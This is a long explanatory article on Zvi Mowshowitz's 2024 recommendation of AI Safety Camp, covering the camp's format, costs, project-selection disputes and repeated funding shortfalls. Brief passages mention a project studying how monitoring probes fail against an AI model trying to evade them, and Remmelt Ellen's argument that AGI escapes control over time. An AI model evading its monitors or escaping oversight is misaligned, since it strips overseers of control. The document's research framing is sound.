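# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 recommendation of AI Safety Camp and the camp's funding shortfall

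## What Mowshowitz recommended, and on what grounds

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is mostly about artificial intelligence. Anonymous donors fund his full-time writing, and he also runs Balsa Research, a small nonprofit that works on American shipping law. AI Safety Camp is a yearly programme that has run since 2018. Small teams work online and part-time for about three months on a project in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Many team members are new to the field.

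Mowshowitz endorsed the camp in a short entry in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), a very long guide for donors. He reviewed dozens of organisations, most of them concerned with AI, and told readers which ones he thought worth funding and how sure he was. The guide grew out of his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's original engineers. SFF invites outsiders, known as recommenders, to evaluate the applicants and say how much each should get. Mowshowitz explained in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that Tallinn set up SFF largely to take the decisions out of his own hands, so that he could talk to people without wondering whether they wanted a donation.

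Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much he or she values the next dollar at each level of funding. The recommenders then take turns giving money to the applicant whose next dollar they value most. For example, a recommender might value the first $50,000 for a small group very highly, because it keeps the only organiser in the job, and the next $200,000 hardly at all. The group would get its $50,000 early and might never get the rest. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the procedure in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* and reports that its core has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a preliminary round of evaluation. SFF expects about 30 hours of work from a recommender, which came to less than nine minutes per application in the 2026 round, when there were more than 200. Mowshowitz has consistently put in more than the required time.

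The 2024 round was Mowshowitz's second. In 2021 he had struggled to find enough good places for the money. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was consistently higher, and nearly all the applicants wanted to grow. He warned readers that he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had relied heavily on heuristics.

### The entry

Mowshowitz's entry for the camp has the same fields as all the others. Under "Focus" he put learning by doing, with participants working on a concrete project. Under "Leaders" he named Remmelt Ellen, Linda Linsefors and Robert Kralisch. He rated "Funding Needed" as Low, meaning that less than about $250,000 would probably fund the organisation fully (Medium extends from there to about $2 million, and High is anything above that). He rated "Confidence Level" as High. In the last line he directs donors to Ellen's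 email address or to Manifund, a public charitable fundraising website, where a gift would help cover stipends for some participants.

Mowshowitz recommends the camp in three sentences. He writes, "By all accounts they are the gold standard for this type of thing," and adds that everyone speaks well of the camp, that he generally likes the format, and that he finds believable the claim that it achieves a lot for its size and cost. He concludes, "If I was going to back something in this section, I'd start here." He doesn't give the cost per participant, the number of alumni or an example of a project. He also doesn't mention the camp's financial trouble, although the camp had nearly closed that year.

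Mowshowitz defines "High" as having enough information to be confident that the organisation is "at least a good pick", which is a minimum standard and not a ranking. Reputation can support that claim, since a programme that many knowledgeable people praise is unlikely to be a bad choice, but a donor cannot use it to estimate how much a further $1,000 would achieve. Mowshowitz was open about this, and told readers to assume that no organisation had received the attention it deserved unless he already knew it from elsewhere.

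A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's 2025 guide pointed out that the "Low" label reflects the size of a group's budget but not how urgently it needs the money. A small organisation that will shut within months without donations gets the same "Low" as one with a full bank account, and someone skimming the list may well pass over it. In 2024 the camp closely resembled the organisation at risk of shutting.

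The section on talent funnels, Mowshowitz's term for organisations whose main product is new people entering a field, has fifteen entries in the 2024 guide. Only three have a High confidence rating, and one of those, Emergent Ventures, is a general grant programme for talented individuals that had not applied to SFF at all. A selection of the ratings from both editions:

| Organisation | What it offers | 2024: funding needed / confidence | 2025: funding needed / confidence |
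|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Team projects for newcomers | Low / High | Low / High |
| Center for Law and AI Risk (2025: Institute for Law and AI Risk) | Small stipends for academics who move into AI safety | Low / High | Low / High |
| Emergent Ventures | Small grants to individuals in any field | Medium / High | Medium / High |
| MATS | Mentorship for new alignment researchers | High / Medium | High / Medium |
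| Talos Network | Fellowships at policy organisations | Medium / Medium | Medium / Low |
| Tarbell | Journalism fellowships | Medium / Low | High / Medium |

Mowshowitz's Medium rating for MATS is puzzling when compared with the camp's. MATS is a selective, full-time programme that pairs new researchers with established mentors, and he wrote that it too was "by all accounts" very good at what it does. He did not explain the difference, but he wrote that donors should fund MATS if, and only if, they want to support beginners in alignment research, which he called a question of prioritisation. The same condition surely applies to the camp, though its entry doesn't include it. The most likely explanation is price. On Mowshowitz's scale, MATS could make good use of more than $2 million, while less than about $250,000 would probably fund the camp fully, so a mistaken bet on the camp wastes far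 less money. He praised the Center for Law and AI Risk for a similar reason, since universities already pay the academics, who respond to remarkably small incentives. The two ratings don't imply that the camp trains researchers better than MATS does.

### The case against funding talent funnels

Just above the camp's entry, Mowshowitz wrote that he was "widely skeptical of prioritizing AI safety talent funnels at this time." As a recommender, he had seen plenty of good organisations that were short of money. If such organisations cannot pay for the work they already want to do, training more people for them mostly adds to the number waiting for funded work. He asked whether talent was really the limiting factor and whether the field was in danger of losing anyone important. He saw no shortage of good people among the applicants and, if anything, a shortage of ability to put them to use.

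He made an exception for leadership and management, which he thought were scarce in both charities and start-ups, and he would have been very interested in a funnel for leaders. He granted that some talent funnels must exist, but guessed that there were already enough and that extra effort would do more elsewhere.

This judgement was about 2024, and he had acted on the opposite one in 2021. SFF then had more money than he had excellent places to put it, so he solicited an application from Emergent Ventures India and gave it a grant. He also accepted that others could reasonably disagree, because developing good talent often brings high returns, especially when people go to work outside the usual AI safety organisations, for instance in government, where they will not compete for the same grants.

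The evidence about scarcity is the weak point. A recommender sees organisations that already have founders and enough staff to write an application, so a lack of people will seldom be their most visible problem. Groups that never formed because nobody suitable was there to start them do not apply. This matters for the camp in particular because its organisers describe it as part talent funnel and part incubator, and some of its alumni have founded organisations.

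When Mowshowitz allocated SFF money in 2024, he followed his own argument and gave low priority to all talent development. He also did so because he expected other recommenders to favour it, which is compatible with thinking well of it himself. He wrote the ratings for donors outside SFF as well. He thought, for example, that organisations that regrant money were clearly wrong choices from inside SFF but reasonable ones for outsiders giving small sums. His recommendation of the camp is therefore meant for other donors who have already decided, against his advice, to fund talent funnels.

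### How the camp quoted the verdict

AI Safety Camp quoted Mowshowitz's verdict in the Manifund appeal for its eleventh edition and dated the quotation November 2024. The quotation is exact except that the organisers replaced "something in this section" with "[a talent funnel]". They left out the doubts that precede the quoted passage.

Substituting "a talent funnel" for "this section" is fair, because the brackets show that someone has altered the text and Mowshowitz's own heading for the section is "Organizations That are Essentially Talent Funnels". The new wording is broader, since the section covers fifteen organisations and "a talent funnel" covers every such programme, but that difference will not have led anyone to donate.

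The omission changes how the quotation reads. In the guide, "If I was going to" follows several paragraphs explaining why Mowshowitz was not inclined to. On a fundraising page, it sounds like a modest way of saying yes. A donor who saw only the quotation would correctly learn that Mowshowitz ranked the camp first among its kind, but not that he doubted whether programs of that kind deserved the money.

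However, the organisers conceded the main objection further down the same page. They wrote that many programmes now train newcomers and that the community's bottlenecks "have shifted to salary funding and org management", which is close to what Mowshowitz had argued. They replied that new people will still be needed later. Institutions may start to take AI risk seriously and create many more positions, and if the organisers have taken other jobs by then, someone will have to rebuild the camp, which would cost more than keeping it running. This is a decent answer to the scarcity argument because it accepts the premise and disputes only how long it will hold. Anyone who read the whole appeal would have seen the objection, though not attributed to Mowshowitz. The appeal quotes him selectively, as fundraising appeals generally do, but does not misrepresent him.

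### Mowshowitz's advice to donors, applied to the camp

Some of the 2024 guide's general advice on how to give bears on the camp more directly than the camp's own entry does. Mowshowitz wants donors to do some retrospective funding, giving people who have done exceptional work extra support beyond the expected value of their next project, without making them prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. A programme with a long record and a fundraiser for nearly every edition is an obvious candidate. Austin Chen, who leads Manifund, gave the camp a small donation on this principle, but admitted having no inside view of its quality and deferring mostly to what others had written online. Praise "by all accounts" can build up in this way, as each supporter adds to the reputation that the next one relies on. Mowshowitz warns donors about such information cascades elsewhere in the guide.

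He also advises against thinking only on the margin, or considering only what one more dollar will do. This advice is somewhat at odds with SFF's procedure, in which recommenders state exactly that. If the organisers' salaries are safe, the next dollar to the camp pays for part of a stipend, and a strictly marginal donor may find that unexciting and give elsewhere. If the salaries are at risk, the next dollar appears to save the whole programme. Donors who respond only to the second situation teach organisations to secure funding for extras and leave their best work at risk, and they punish any group that runs lean and covers its core costs first. In the 2025 edition, Mowshowitz was blunter and told donors who always insist on being the funder of last resort to stop.

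Under this principle, the reason to give to the camp has to be its work, which predates the shortfall, and the threat of closure is not in itself a reason. The entry doesn't mention the camp's finances. Lack of time or information seems a better explanation for this than the principle, because Mowshowitz does mention money trouble in other entries, such as the one for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

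His advice on local knowledge, by contrast, gives outside donors a reason for caution. He argues that the best opportunities that everyone can see probably have funders already, so the visible ones still looking for money are those that others have passed over. The camp is highly visible for a small programme. Before giving much, a stranger should therefore find out why larger donors held back. Chen asked and remained "quite confused". People who know the work at first hand are in a better position. Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in the sixth edition and later worked at Apollo Research, argued on the appeal page that the usual funders had been wrong about the camp repeatedly and in the same direction. Mowshowitz wants donors to act on that kind of information, though Bushnaq is hardly neutral, since he credits the camp with an earlier start in the field.

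Finally, he tells readers not to fund an organisation that advocates what they believe to be bad policy. Ellen coordinates a group of camp projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, and estimated that there are about five of them a year, with roughly five times as many projects on other subjects. Chen named the stop or pause projects as a reason for not giving more. A donor who supports a pause will count them in the camp's favour. Mowshowitz's entry does not mention them, so readers have to find out about them on their own before they can decide whether this advice rules out the camp.

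### The later editions

The second edition of the guide, in November 2025, repeats the verdict on the camp word for word and lists the same focus, leaders and both ratings. Only the donation option differs. Mowshowitz points donors to a donation matched by SFF to support the next projects, instead of a Manifund donation for stipends.

Mowshowitz did revise other entries. He moved Tarbell up and Talos down, and added that MATS's recruits were now outstanding. The camp's entry still lists Linsefors as a leader, although the appeal for the eleventh edition had already announced that Linsefors would take a break from organising. Mowshowitz had written that his confidence would be somewhat lower wherever he had last investigated in 2024 and heard nothing since. Either he had heard something about the camp, or the reduction was too small to change a three-step rating. AI Safety Camp reused the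 quotation in its next appeal and changed the date to November 2025. That date is correct, since the words appeared in that month's guide, but it makes a judgement formed in 2024 look newer than it probably is.

The argument around the entry had changed. Mowshowitz was still sceptical of talent funnels, but less so than a year before. The main new consideration was that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be able to sell shares and give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money set aside for charity. If far more funding arrives by the time today's trainees are ready to work, the shortage he saw in 2024 may reverse, making it more attractive to expand the pool of people. The camp's organisers had made much the same bet in their appeal. He also thought it plausible that the leading AI companies would hire every strong safety candidate they could find.

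That last prospect also worried him, because a talent funnel can supply the companies with people who make AI more capable. He suspected that talent funnels would still get more than their ideal share of attention and funding, but that extra money would be useful in places "careful to avoid being lab talent funnels." He did not say whether the camp was such a place. Its organisers have written that they consider jobs at OpenAI net negative and are seriously concerned about jobs at the other leading companies, so they do intend to avoid being a funnel. Some alumni have still gone to OpenAI and DeepMind, which Ellen has called a reason not to donate.

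Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. In July 2026 Mowshowitz still planned to publish a third edition of the guide "soon". On 1 December, in *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that he had not had the time. He instead updated his top picks, focusing on Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which funders coordinate their giving through SFF's procedure. The guide's latest entry on the camp is therefore from 2025, and it repeats the 2024 wording.

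## How the camp runs remote research projects

Mowshowitz liked the camp's format but didn't describe it. The format depends on research leads, whom the camp now calls project leads. Each lead proposes a project, picks a team and works on the project with them. The organisers choose the leads and help them plan, but have little to do with a project once it starts.

### One yearly cycle

AI Safety Camp follows nearly the same calendar each year. For the eleventh edition, in early 2026, it took applications from project leads until 28 September 2025. Applicants proposing a research project needed some research experience, such as a year of a PhD. Those proposing to campaign against harmful AI development needed to have overseen similar work or have a solid plan for recruiting people who had. Applicants didn't need an original idea, as long as they understood the idea and credited its source.

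Everyone who applies to lead an AI Safety Camp project writes a plan using the camp's template. They explain how the project would reduce the risk from advanced AI if it succeeded, and what would have to be true about AI or society for that to work. They also describe the first step, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. In a separate section, they cover ways the project could make the world worse, such as by helping someone build more capable AI, but these don't include merely failing to finish.

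The organisers comment on the plan, and in 2025 they promised at least one call to everyone who applied on time. Applicants had until 19 October to revise their plans, and the organisers judged only the revised version. They asked whether the project would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might cause, and whether the lead had the skill and time to finish it. They reject any project they expect to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

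The camp then posts accepted plans on its website, and would-be team members apply to the projects they like. Leads read the applications, interview candidates and choose their teams, which usually have three to five people including the lead. In the eleventh edition, leads had until 21 December to choose. Teams then worked ten hours a week from 12 January to 19 April, with a weekly meeting, alongside jobs and degrees. The programme ends with presentations, though some teams continue on their own. The twelfth edition is now at the selection stage. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the window for team applications as 13 to 29 November.

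The projects vary widely. In one that AI Safety Camp listed for 2026, Adrians Skapars planned to study when probes (simple classifiers that monitor an AI model for worrying behaviour) fail on new data or against a model that is trying to evade them. In another, Will Petillo set out to model the ways countries might reach a treaty pausing AI development.

### From mentors to research leads

The early camps met in person, the third of them in a Spanish hotel. When COVID struck in 2020, the organisers quickly moved the fourth edition online. Ellen considers the third and fourth editions the weakest the camp has run, and both had very little money. Working online saves the cost of venues and flights and opens the camp to people who can't move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. But participants probably get less encouragement online. A former participant, commenting on Arb Research's *Impact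 Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, thought the main benefit had been encouragement to believe they could do this work at all, and imagined that this would be twenty times stronger in person.

The second change was in who leads the teams. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, describe a programme that connects interested people with a research mentor. The sixth edition worked this way, with established mentors proposing the projects. But there are few such mentors, and every training programme wants them. From the eighth edition, in 2023, the organisers relied instead on leads who applied through an open call, many of them unknown in the field.

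Linsefors said that leading a project is much easier than mentoring, in answer to the worry that inexperienced people are now leading inexperienced people. Leading one well-planned project doesn't require being able to give general guidance on research. Leads must also do a good share of the work themselves, which few senior researchers would have time for. The organisers also let leads choose their team members. Selection had been the organisers' most time-consuming task, and they had often been unsure how to judge whether someone suited a specialised project.

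Under this format, mentors' time no longer limited the camp, but organisers' time did. After the ninth edition, in 2024, AI Safety Camp called individual feedback on proposals "the biggest bottleneck in our system". That edition had the most participants so far (159) and the fewest staff (two). Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors (2024) announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they were running it without funds, and gave the number of participants as 130, on 26 projects. The lower figure probably leaves out the leads, since a cost calculation from the same period uses 130 for participants other than leads, up from 32 in the fourth edition.

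For its tenth edition, in 2025, the camp received 405 applications for 32 projects, up 65 per cent and 19 per cent respectively from the year before. If each project lead took two to four people, there were 64 to 128 places, enough for roughly a sixth to a third of applicants. The eleventh edition was of similar size. The camp reported that Kralisch had evaluated 31 research proposals and accepted 19, while the number of projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI had doubled to 10. The camp's website listed 27 public projects, slightly fewer than the combined total of 29.

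### What it costs

In late 2023 the organisers published two example budgets for a future edition, both based on $7,000 per organiser per month.

| | Without stipends | With stipends |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 2 people, 4 months: $56,000 | 3 people, 6 months: $126,000 |
| Software and similar | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Stipends | $0 | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |
| Per participant, if there are 160 | about $360 | about $1,960 |

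The organisers guessed that the camp would have 160 participants on the larger budget, with 40 leads and 120 team members. They gave no number for the smaller budget. With only 100 participants, the cost per person would be $580 or $3,130, depending on the budget, which is close to the $600 to $3,000 that the camp has quoted.

Stipends account for about $1,160 of the $1,600 difference between the two versions, and the rest pays for more staff. In the version with the lowest cost per participant, the organisers do only the minimum needed to get projects started and give the teams no continuing support.

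The camp pays a project lead $1,500 and a team member $1,000 if they say the money would help their work. A team member who works ten hours a week for fourteen weeks therefore earns about $7 an hour, which is too little to live on, and many participants get nothing. Most of what goes into a camp project is unpaid work, which doesn't appear in either budget and is a large part of why the camp looks so cheap.

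Commenting on Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again* (2025), John Salter suspected that stipends made up more than 80 per cent of the costs and brought less than 20 per cent of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that they would make up 76 per cent of the fully funded budget for the eleventh edition, and agreed that they were probably not worth much more than 20 per cent of the value. This share of the budget is higher than in the table because the organisers had cut everything else. If the 76 and 20 per cent figures are right, a dollar spent on the rest of the programme brings about thirteen times as much benefit as a dollar spent on stipends.

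This shows that stipends are a lower priority, and the organisers had already ranked them last. Linsefors pointed out that stipends can still be worth paying for even if they are less necessary than the rest. She thought that stipends for people in low-income countries were probably cost-effective, but that for everyone else the money would do more as a reserve for future camps. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and returned as a lead, reported that his stipend had eased his worries about money and let him concentrate on the project. The organisers also see stipends as a way to get people to commit. They have since moved towards Linsefors's position. Leads used to have first claim on the money, but for the eleventh edition the organisers had no stipend money when they invited applications, and planned to limit any that arrived to people in low-income countries.

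### A different design from MATS

Unlike the camp, MATS, the programme donors most often compare it with, is selective, full-time and in person, in Berkeley or London. According to cleverhack, a MATS participant currently gets $1,250 a week for 12 weeks, plus $2,000 a week for computing. That comes to $39,000 before housing, meals or staff. For its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp is budgeting up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, shared by the whole team.

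Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the camp in 2021–22 and has also been through MATS, guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. He presented this as a personal opinion without further research, but it holds up reasonably well per participant. Another commenter put MATS at around $50,000 a person, which would make the camp's figure $1,000, well within its range. Part of the gap is because MATS takes twelve full-time weeks, or about 480 hours, compared with 140 at the camp. Per hour of participation, the camp would be about fifteen times cheaper.

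Price alone doesn't determine which programme is the better use of money, and Hobbhahn didn't claim that the camp was 50 times better value. He thought it had less total impact than MATS and lower-quality projects, but that its low cost and low demands on people's time easily justified keeping it. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants are less talented on average. She argued that MATS can't grow to take everyone worth training, and that some people go from the camp to MATS after showing ability that MATS's selection had not yet recognised. A part-time programme also reaches people who can't leave a job for three months. I see little reason why a donor would have to believe in only one of the two models.

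### The dispute over how the camp chooses projects

The camp accepts any project that meets its minimum standard, so projects don't compete for places. Each organiser can accept projects independently. For the ninth edition, the organisers turned down a third of the proposals to stop or restrict AI and a fifth of the rest.

Before the 2023 edition, Oliver Habryka evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made mostly small grants for reducing existential risk. He looked at each research lead and team and was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but recommended against a grant. He did not object to the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp, but he thought the old results were little evidence of how well the new format would work. Because the new format relied on the research leads, he thought a funder should judge the camp by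 their quality, which he found markedly worse than in past years.

Linsefors replied that any one reader will always find most projects on such a varied list poor, and that another reader would pick out different ones as good. She thinks the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people find such things by following their own ideas. She argued that participants are adults who can read a project plan and decide whether it deserves their time, and that even a mediocre project will teach most of them more than they would learn alone. She is strictest about harm, and rejects projects for that reason more readily than for being unpromising.

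How well this answers Habryka's criticism depends on what the camp is for. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation of the earlier format, distinguishes several possible purposes, including educating people, letting them test their fit and producing useful research. Habryka's assessment counts heavily against the camp as a source of research, but less so as a place to learn.

Leong's criticism also applies to what participants learn. He valued the camp highly but wanted it to filter projects more, because newcomers are the least able to tell a promising direction from a poor one. If the camp insisted on a strong account of how each project would help, participants would learn to think that way. Linsefors answered that the camp already requires an account that makes sense. That is a lower standard than a strong account, and the organisers have said they may accept projects they don't consider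 a priority.

The organisers have since moved closer to Leong's view. Kralisch rejected 12 of 31 research proposals (39 per cent) for the eleventh edition, up from a fifth two years earlier. The organisers plan to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously for the twelfth.

### Ellen's views and the pause projects

In January 2025 Habryka said his main reason for not supporting the camp was instead Ellen's reasoning about whether AI can be controlled. Ellen believes that no method can permanently ensure the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas. He argues that as such a system grows, the ways its parts can affect the world multiply faster than any control system's ability to detect and correct them. Something like natural selection then favours the effects that escape correction, and some of those would be lethal.

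Habryka found Ellen's arguments incomprehensible and thought Ellen made wrong claims with great confidence. People near the camp had told him that it had got worse as a result, and he knew of several people who hesitated to take part. Without these concerns, he would have considered filling the funding gap himself. His best guess was that closing the camp would be slightly good.

Ellen objected that Habryka was passing judgement without saying which step of the argument failed. Habryka replied that people had already spent many hours explaining their objections. Linsefors asked how Ellen's views could have lowered the quality of the projects, since Ellen had not accepted any project that she would have rejected, and the organisers mostly leave teams alone.

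Bushnaq's reply carries some weight because he shares the doubt. He argued with Ellen about control during the sixth edition, found Ellen's case unconvincing and eventually gave up arguing. He still thought that edition was fantastic, had heard good things about later ones, and supported the camp again. His experience is good evidence that a camp can go well with Ellen as an organiser, but weaker evidence about the current format, because established mentors proposed the projects in his year. The jump in applications for 2025 suggests that Ellen's reputation was not keeping many people away, though it doesn't show whether the strongest candidates were put off.

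Habryka called trying to stop AI "pretty reasonable and good", and his complaint was not about that. Chen disliked the polarisation he thought such projects bring, and said that if he had to choose a side, he might well prefer AGI sooner. Ellen answered that a slowdown would give alignment researchers more time and need not divide people. Ellen worries more about technical projects that help companies make dangerous systems look safe. Linsefors favours both kinds of work, and it was her idea to list the stop and pause projects first on the website.

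The label covers very different activities. Petillo's project builds a model, while another in the same edition recruited organisers for nonviolent resistance on behalf of the activist group Stop AI. Projects under this label made up about a third of the eleventh edition, up from about a sixth in the two before it.

A commenter on *Funding Case*, an appeal by Remmelt Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024), suggested letting donors choose which kind of project to fund. Ellen was reluctant because separate fundraising can set people within the camp against each other. By the following year, the camp was accepting earmarked gifts of $5,000 or more. Funding can be only partly separated by project, since by Ellen's account the organisers spend more than half their time on communications and logistics that serve every team.

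## How the money ran out, and who paid

AI Safety Camp has had no steady funder. Ellen recalled in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that the organisers ran the camp on very little money in some years and suddenly received a large grant in others. In 2021, after two thinly funded editions, they received $85,000 from LTFF and $35,000 from what Ellen calls SFP, presumably Survival and Flourishing Projects, a sister programme of SFF.

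### The FTX freeze

Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists a later, larger grant of $290,000 in June 2022, for part of the two directors' salaries and the costs of a physical camp. The listing doesn't give the funder, but it was very probably the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was then giving away large sums for AI safety. The organisers have confirmed that they received FTX money.

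FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The administrators of a bankrupt company can demand back gifts it made before it failed (a clawback), even if the charity that received them has already spent the money. AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case this happened. The organisers wrote in their Manifund appeal that they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff in June 2023. This is probably the same money, since three salaries at the camp's usual $7,000 a month come to $252,000 a year.

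The operations coordinator had to leave. The camp still had $99,000 from SFF, but SFF had earmarked it for participant stipends, so the organisers could not use it to pay themselves. Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

### Two appeals and two late rescues

In December 2023 the organisers asked the public to fund a tenth edition through Manifund, where projects receive the money donors offer only if the offers reach a minimum, in this case about $28,000. By 24 January 2024 five donors had offered $7,000. Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors then published their warning that this might be the last camp. Bushnaq had separately given €5,000 because it seemed insane to him that nobody was funding the camp.

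Manifund's staff extended the deadline by two weeks, which Ellen said kept the fundraiser from being cancelled. Offers then came in quickly. Ellen's Manifund transaction record shows a first withdrawal of $48,257 within about a month of the warning, which matches the sum of the first 17 gifts. Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, praised the organisers for drawing in many members of the effective altruism community instead of one established funder. There were many donors, but two gifts of $15,000 each made up 62 per cent of the $48,257. By the following November, the Manifund total had reached $65,483. Other private donors gave $7,500, which probably includes Bushnaq's gift.

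These donations didn't cover the full cost of the tenth edition. In about July 2024, Ellen announced that the organisers had found funds for their back pay and the next edition's salaries, with some left for stipends and a trial organiser. The edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers and $76,000 for stipends. The camp reported raising only $103,000 in 2024, including $30,000 from SFF, so more than $80,000 must have come from elsewhere. Ellen didn't name the source, but the frozen FTX money is one possibility. The small donations mainly helped by letting the organisers start preparing before they knew how they would pay for the rest.

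The $30,000 from SFF was in speculation grants, which are smaller and faster than its main-round grants. The camp got nothing in the main round. One piece of feedback came from a self-described "big believer in this project". The other was a general explanation that SFF had about 100 projects to consider and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community. Mowshowitz, one of that round's recommenders, then endorsed the camp to outside donors in November.

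Remmelt Ellen and colleagues published the appeal for the eleventh edition on 23 December 2024. It set out what each level of funding would buy:

| Raised | What the organisers would do | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | No full edition; about $18,000 each for Ellen and Kralisch, including leftover funds | 10 |
| $40,000 | A full edition with two organisers, paid $30,500 each | 25 |
| $70,000 | Hire a third organiser | 35 |
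| $300,000 | Pay stipends | 40 |

Four weeks later donors had offered about $6,000, and the appeal would lapse on 1 February unless it reached $15,000. On 21 January the organisers published another warning, Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again*. The appeal went on to raise exactly $40,000, enough for the full edition. Seventeen gifts came to $7,980, a gift of $12,020 brought the total to $20,000, and another of $20,000 doubled it. The sizes of the two largest gifts suggest that someone was aiming at the target. Later gifts, including Bushnaq's second donation, $5,000 in autumn 2025, raised the total to $45,185.

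A commenter warned the organisers that they could write "this may be the last AI Safety Camp" only so many times, and that donors would want to see the programme restructured into something more viable. The commenter also thought the $300,000 goal put people off because it didn't show how little the camp needed to survive. One of the organisers answered that the camp had survived every year by running the programme they thought best, and asked for more evidence that restructuring would help.

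### Why the large funders held back

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder in the field, and commenters repeatedly asked why it wasn't funding the camp. Ellen gave several reasons in 2024. The camp had never made a full application because it didn't fit Open Philanthropy's programmes, which supported individuals early in their careers, university courses and selective schemes for highly talented young people. In early 2023 it had sent a short application asking Open Philanthropy to replace the FTX money, but was unsuccessful. Ellen had also heard that another organisation had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, which neither Ellen nor Linsefors was prepared to do. Ellen had also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies, and stood by the criticism but admitted that it was "quite in your face".

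This is one side's account, and the story about the other organisation is hearsay. Open Philanthropy has commented only briefly. A former participant had argued that Ellen's public stances made a grant politically impossible. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team replied that they had evaluated the camp and that its leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had played no part in the decision not to fund it. Such involvement alone would be unlikely to weigh much in such decisions. The reply rules out one popular theory but leaves the actual reason unknown. It also suggests that Open Philanthropy assessed the camp more seriously than Ellen described, perhaps for a later application, since Linsefors was working on one in 2024.

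LTFF had funded earlier editions but turned the camp down before the 2023 edition, when Habryka found most of the research leads unpromising. In the appeal for the tenth edition, the organisers wrote that the person who had last evaluated them for both SFF and LTFF was now too busy, but guessed that he wouldn't be very interested in most of the projects. That person was probably Habryka. If so, the same person's opinion counted at two of the camp's main funders, so the second refusal was weaker evidence than it looked. Linsefors also pointed out that LTFF's refusal coincided with the fall in AI safety funding after FTX collapsed. When less money is available, a programme can lose funding without getting any worse.

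The organisers accepted part of the blame. They had spent little time networking or explaining their views to funders. Linsefors had found earlier rejections so painful that she no longer wrote grant applications, which left most of the fundraising to Ellen. One organiser acknowledged that Ellen's public image was an obstacle to funding, but added that there would be no camp without Ellen.

Smaller donors noticed that the large ones were missing. One, Jason, offered $500 for the eleventh edition, although he shared Chen's confusion about why others weren't excited. He reasoned that his offer would only take effect if other people together offered about 30 times as much, in which case the question would matter less. Manifund's minimum lets donors make cautious offers like this at little risk. But if every donor waits for reassurance from the rest, a good project can miss its minimum even though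 no one has found a fault in it.

### Whether the recommendation raised money

When Mowshowitz's guide directed donors to Ellen and Manifund in late November 2024, the camp was still raising money on Manifund for its tenth edition. Over the next three months, that page received five donations totalling $2,970, including $2,600 from one donor. The total would pay for fewer than three team members' stipends. The guide may not have prompted any of these donations, since the organisers were also asking for stipend funds themselves. The $65,500 they reported on 23 December matches the total before the five donations, so if that figure was up to date, none of them had arrived by then.

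The appeal for the eleventh edition quoted Mowshowitz prominently, and donors offered about $6,000 in four weeks. A year earlier, without the quotation, they had offered $7,000 in roughly the same time, plus Bushnaq's €5,000. The figures up to 21 January show no improvement on the year before, although Ellen thought in mid-January that donations were coming in faster. Money was scarcer in the second year, so the endorsement may have prevented a worse result.

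Few donors gave reasons, and those who did mostly wrote about their own time at the camp. Jay Bailey, who gave $1,000, thought the camp was the cheapest way he knew to turn money into AI safety talent, and said this view was "largely based on vibes". Jason cited the alumni's comments and the organisers' case for their past impact. Chen wrote that the camp "comes well-endorsed", which could well refer to Mowshowitz, though Chen didn't name him.

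Two gifts brought the eleventh edition to $40,000 and made up 80 per cent of that sum. Neither donor is named in Ellen's transaction record. The donors may have read the guide, but the tenth edition's appeal had followed the same course before the guide existed: a slow start, a public warning, then a rush of money that included two large gifts. The approaching deadline explains both rescues better than the recommendation does.

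The public record doesn't show whether Mowshowitz's recommendation raised any money. The Manifund figures make it unlikely that many of his readers gave through the site that winter, but they don't cover any money donors sent after emailing Ellen. One of the organisers has also said that some people gave anonymously because they didn't want to link their reputations to the camp's.

### The 2025 award and the twelfth edition

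Mowshowitz may have helped the camp more as a recommender than as a writer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $200,000 for AI Safety Camp. Of this, $90,000 was unconditional, including an earlier $20,000 speculation grant. The other $110,000 was a pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar until 31 March 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divided its recommenders into three panels that year, and the whole award came from the Freedom Track, whose members were Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and an anonymous recommender. Watson had given the camp $200 during the previous appeal and credited it with supporting Watson's own AI safety projects over several editions. SFF designed its process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so any of the three could have secured much of the award. The same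 panel recommended nothing for MATS, which got $289,000 from the Main Track. This fits Mowshowitz's higher confidence in the camp than in MATS, but it is weak evidence of how he voted. If he was responsible for the award, his place on the panel brought the camp far more money than his guide can be shown to have raised.

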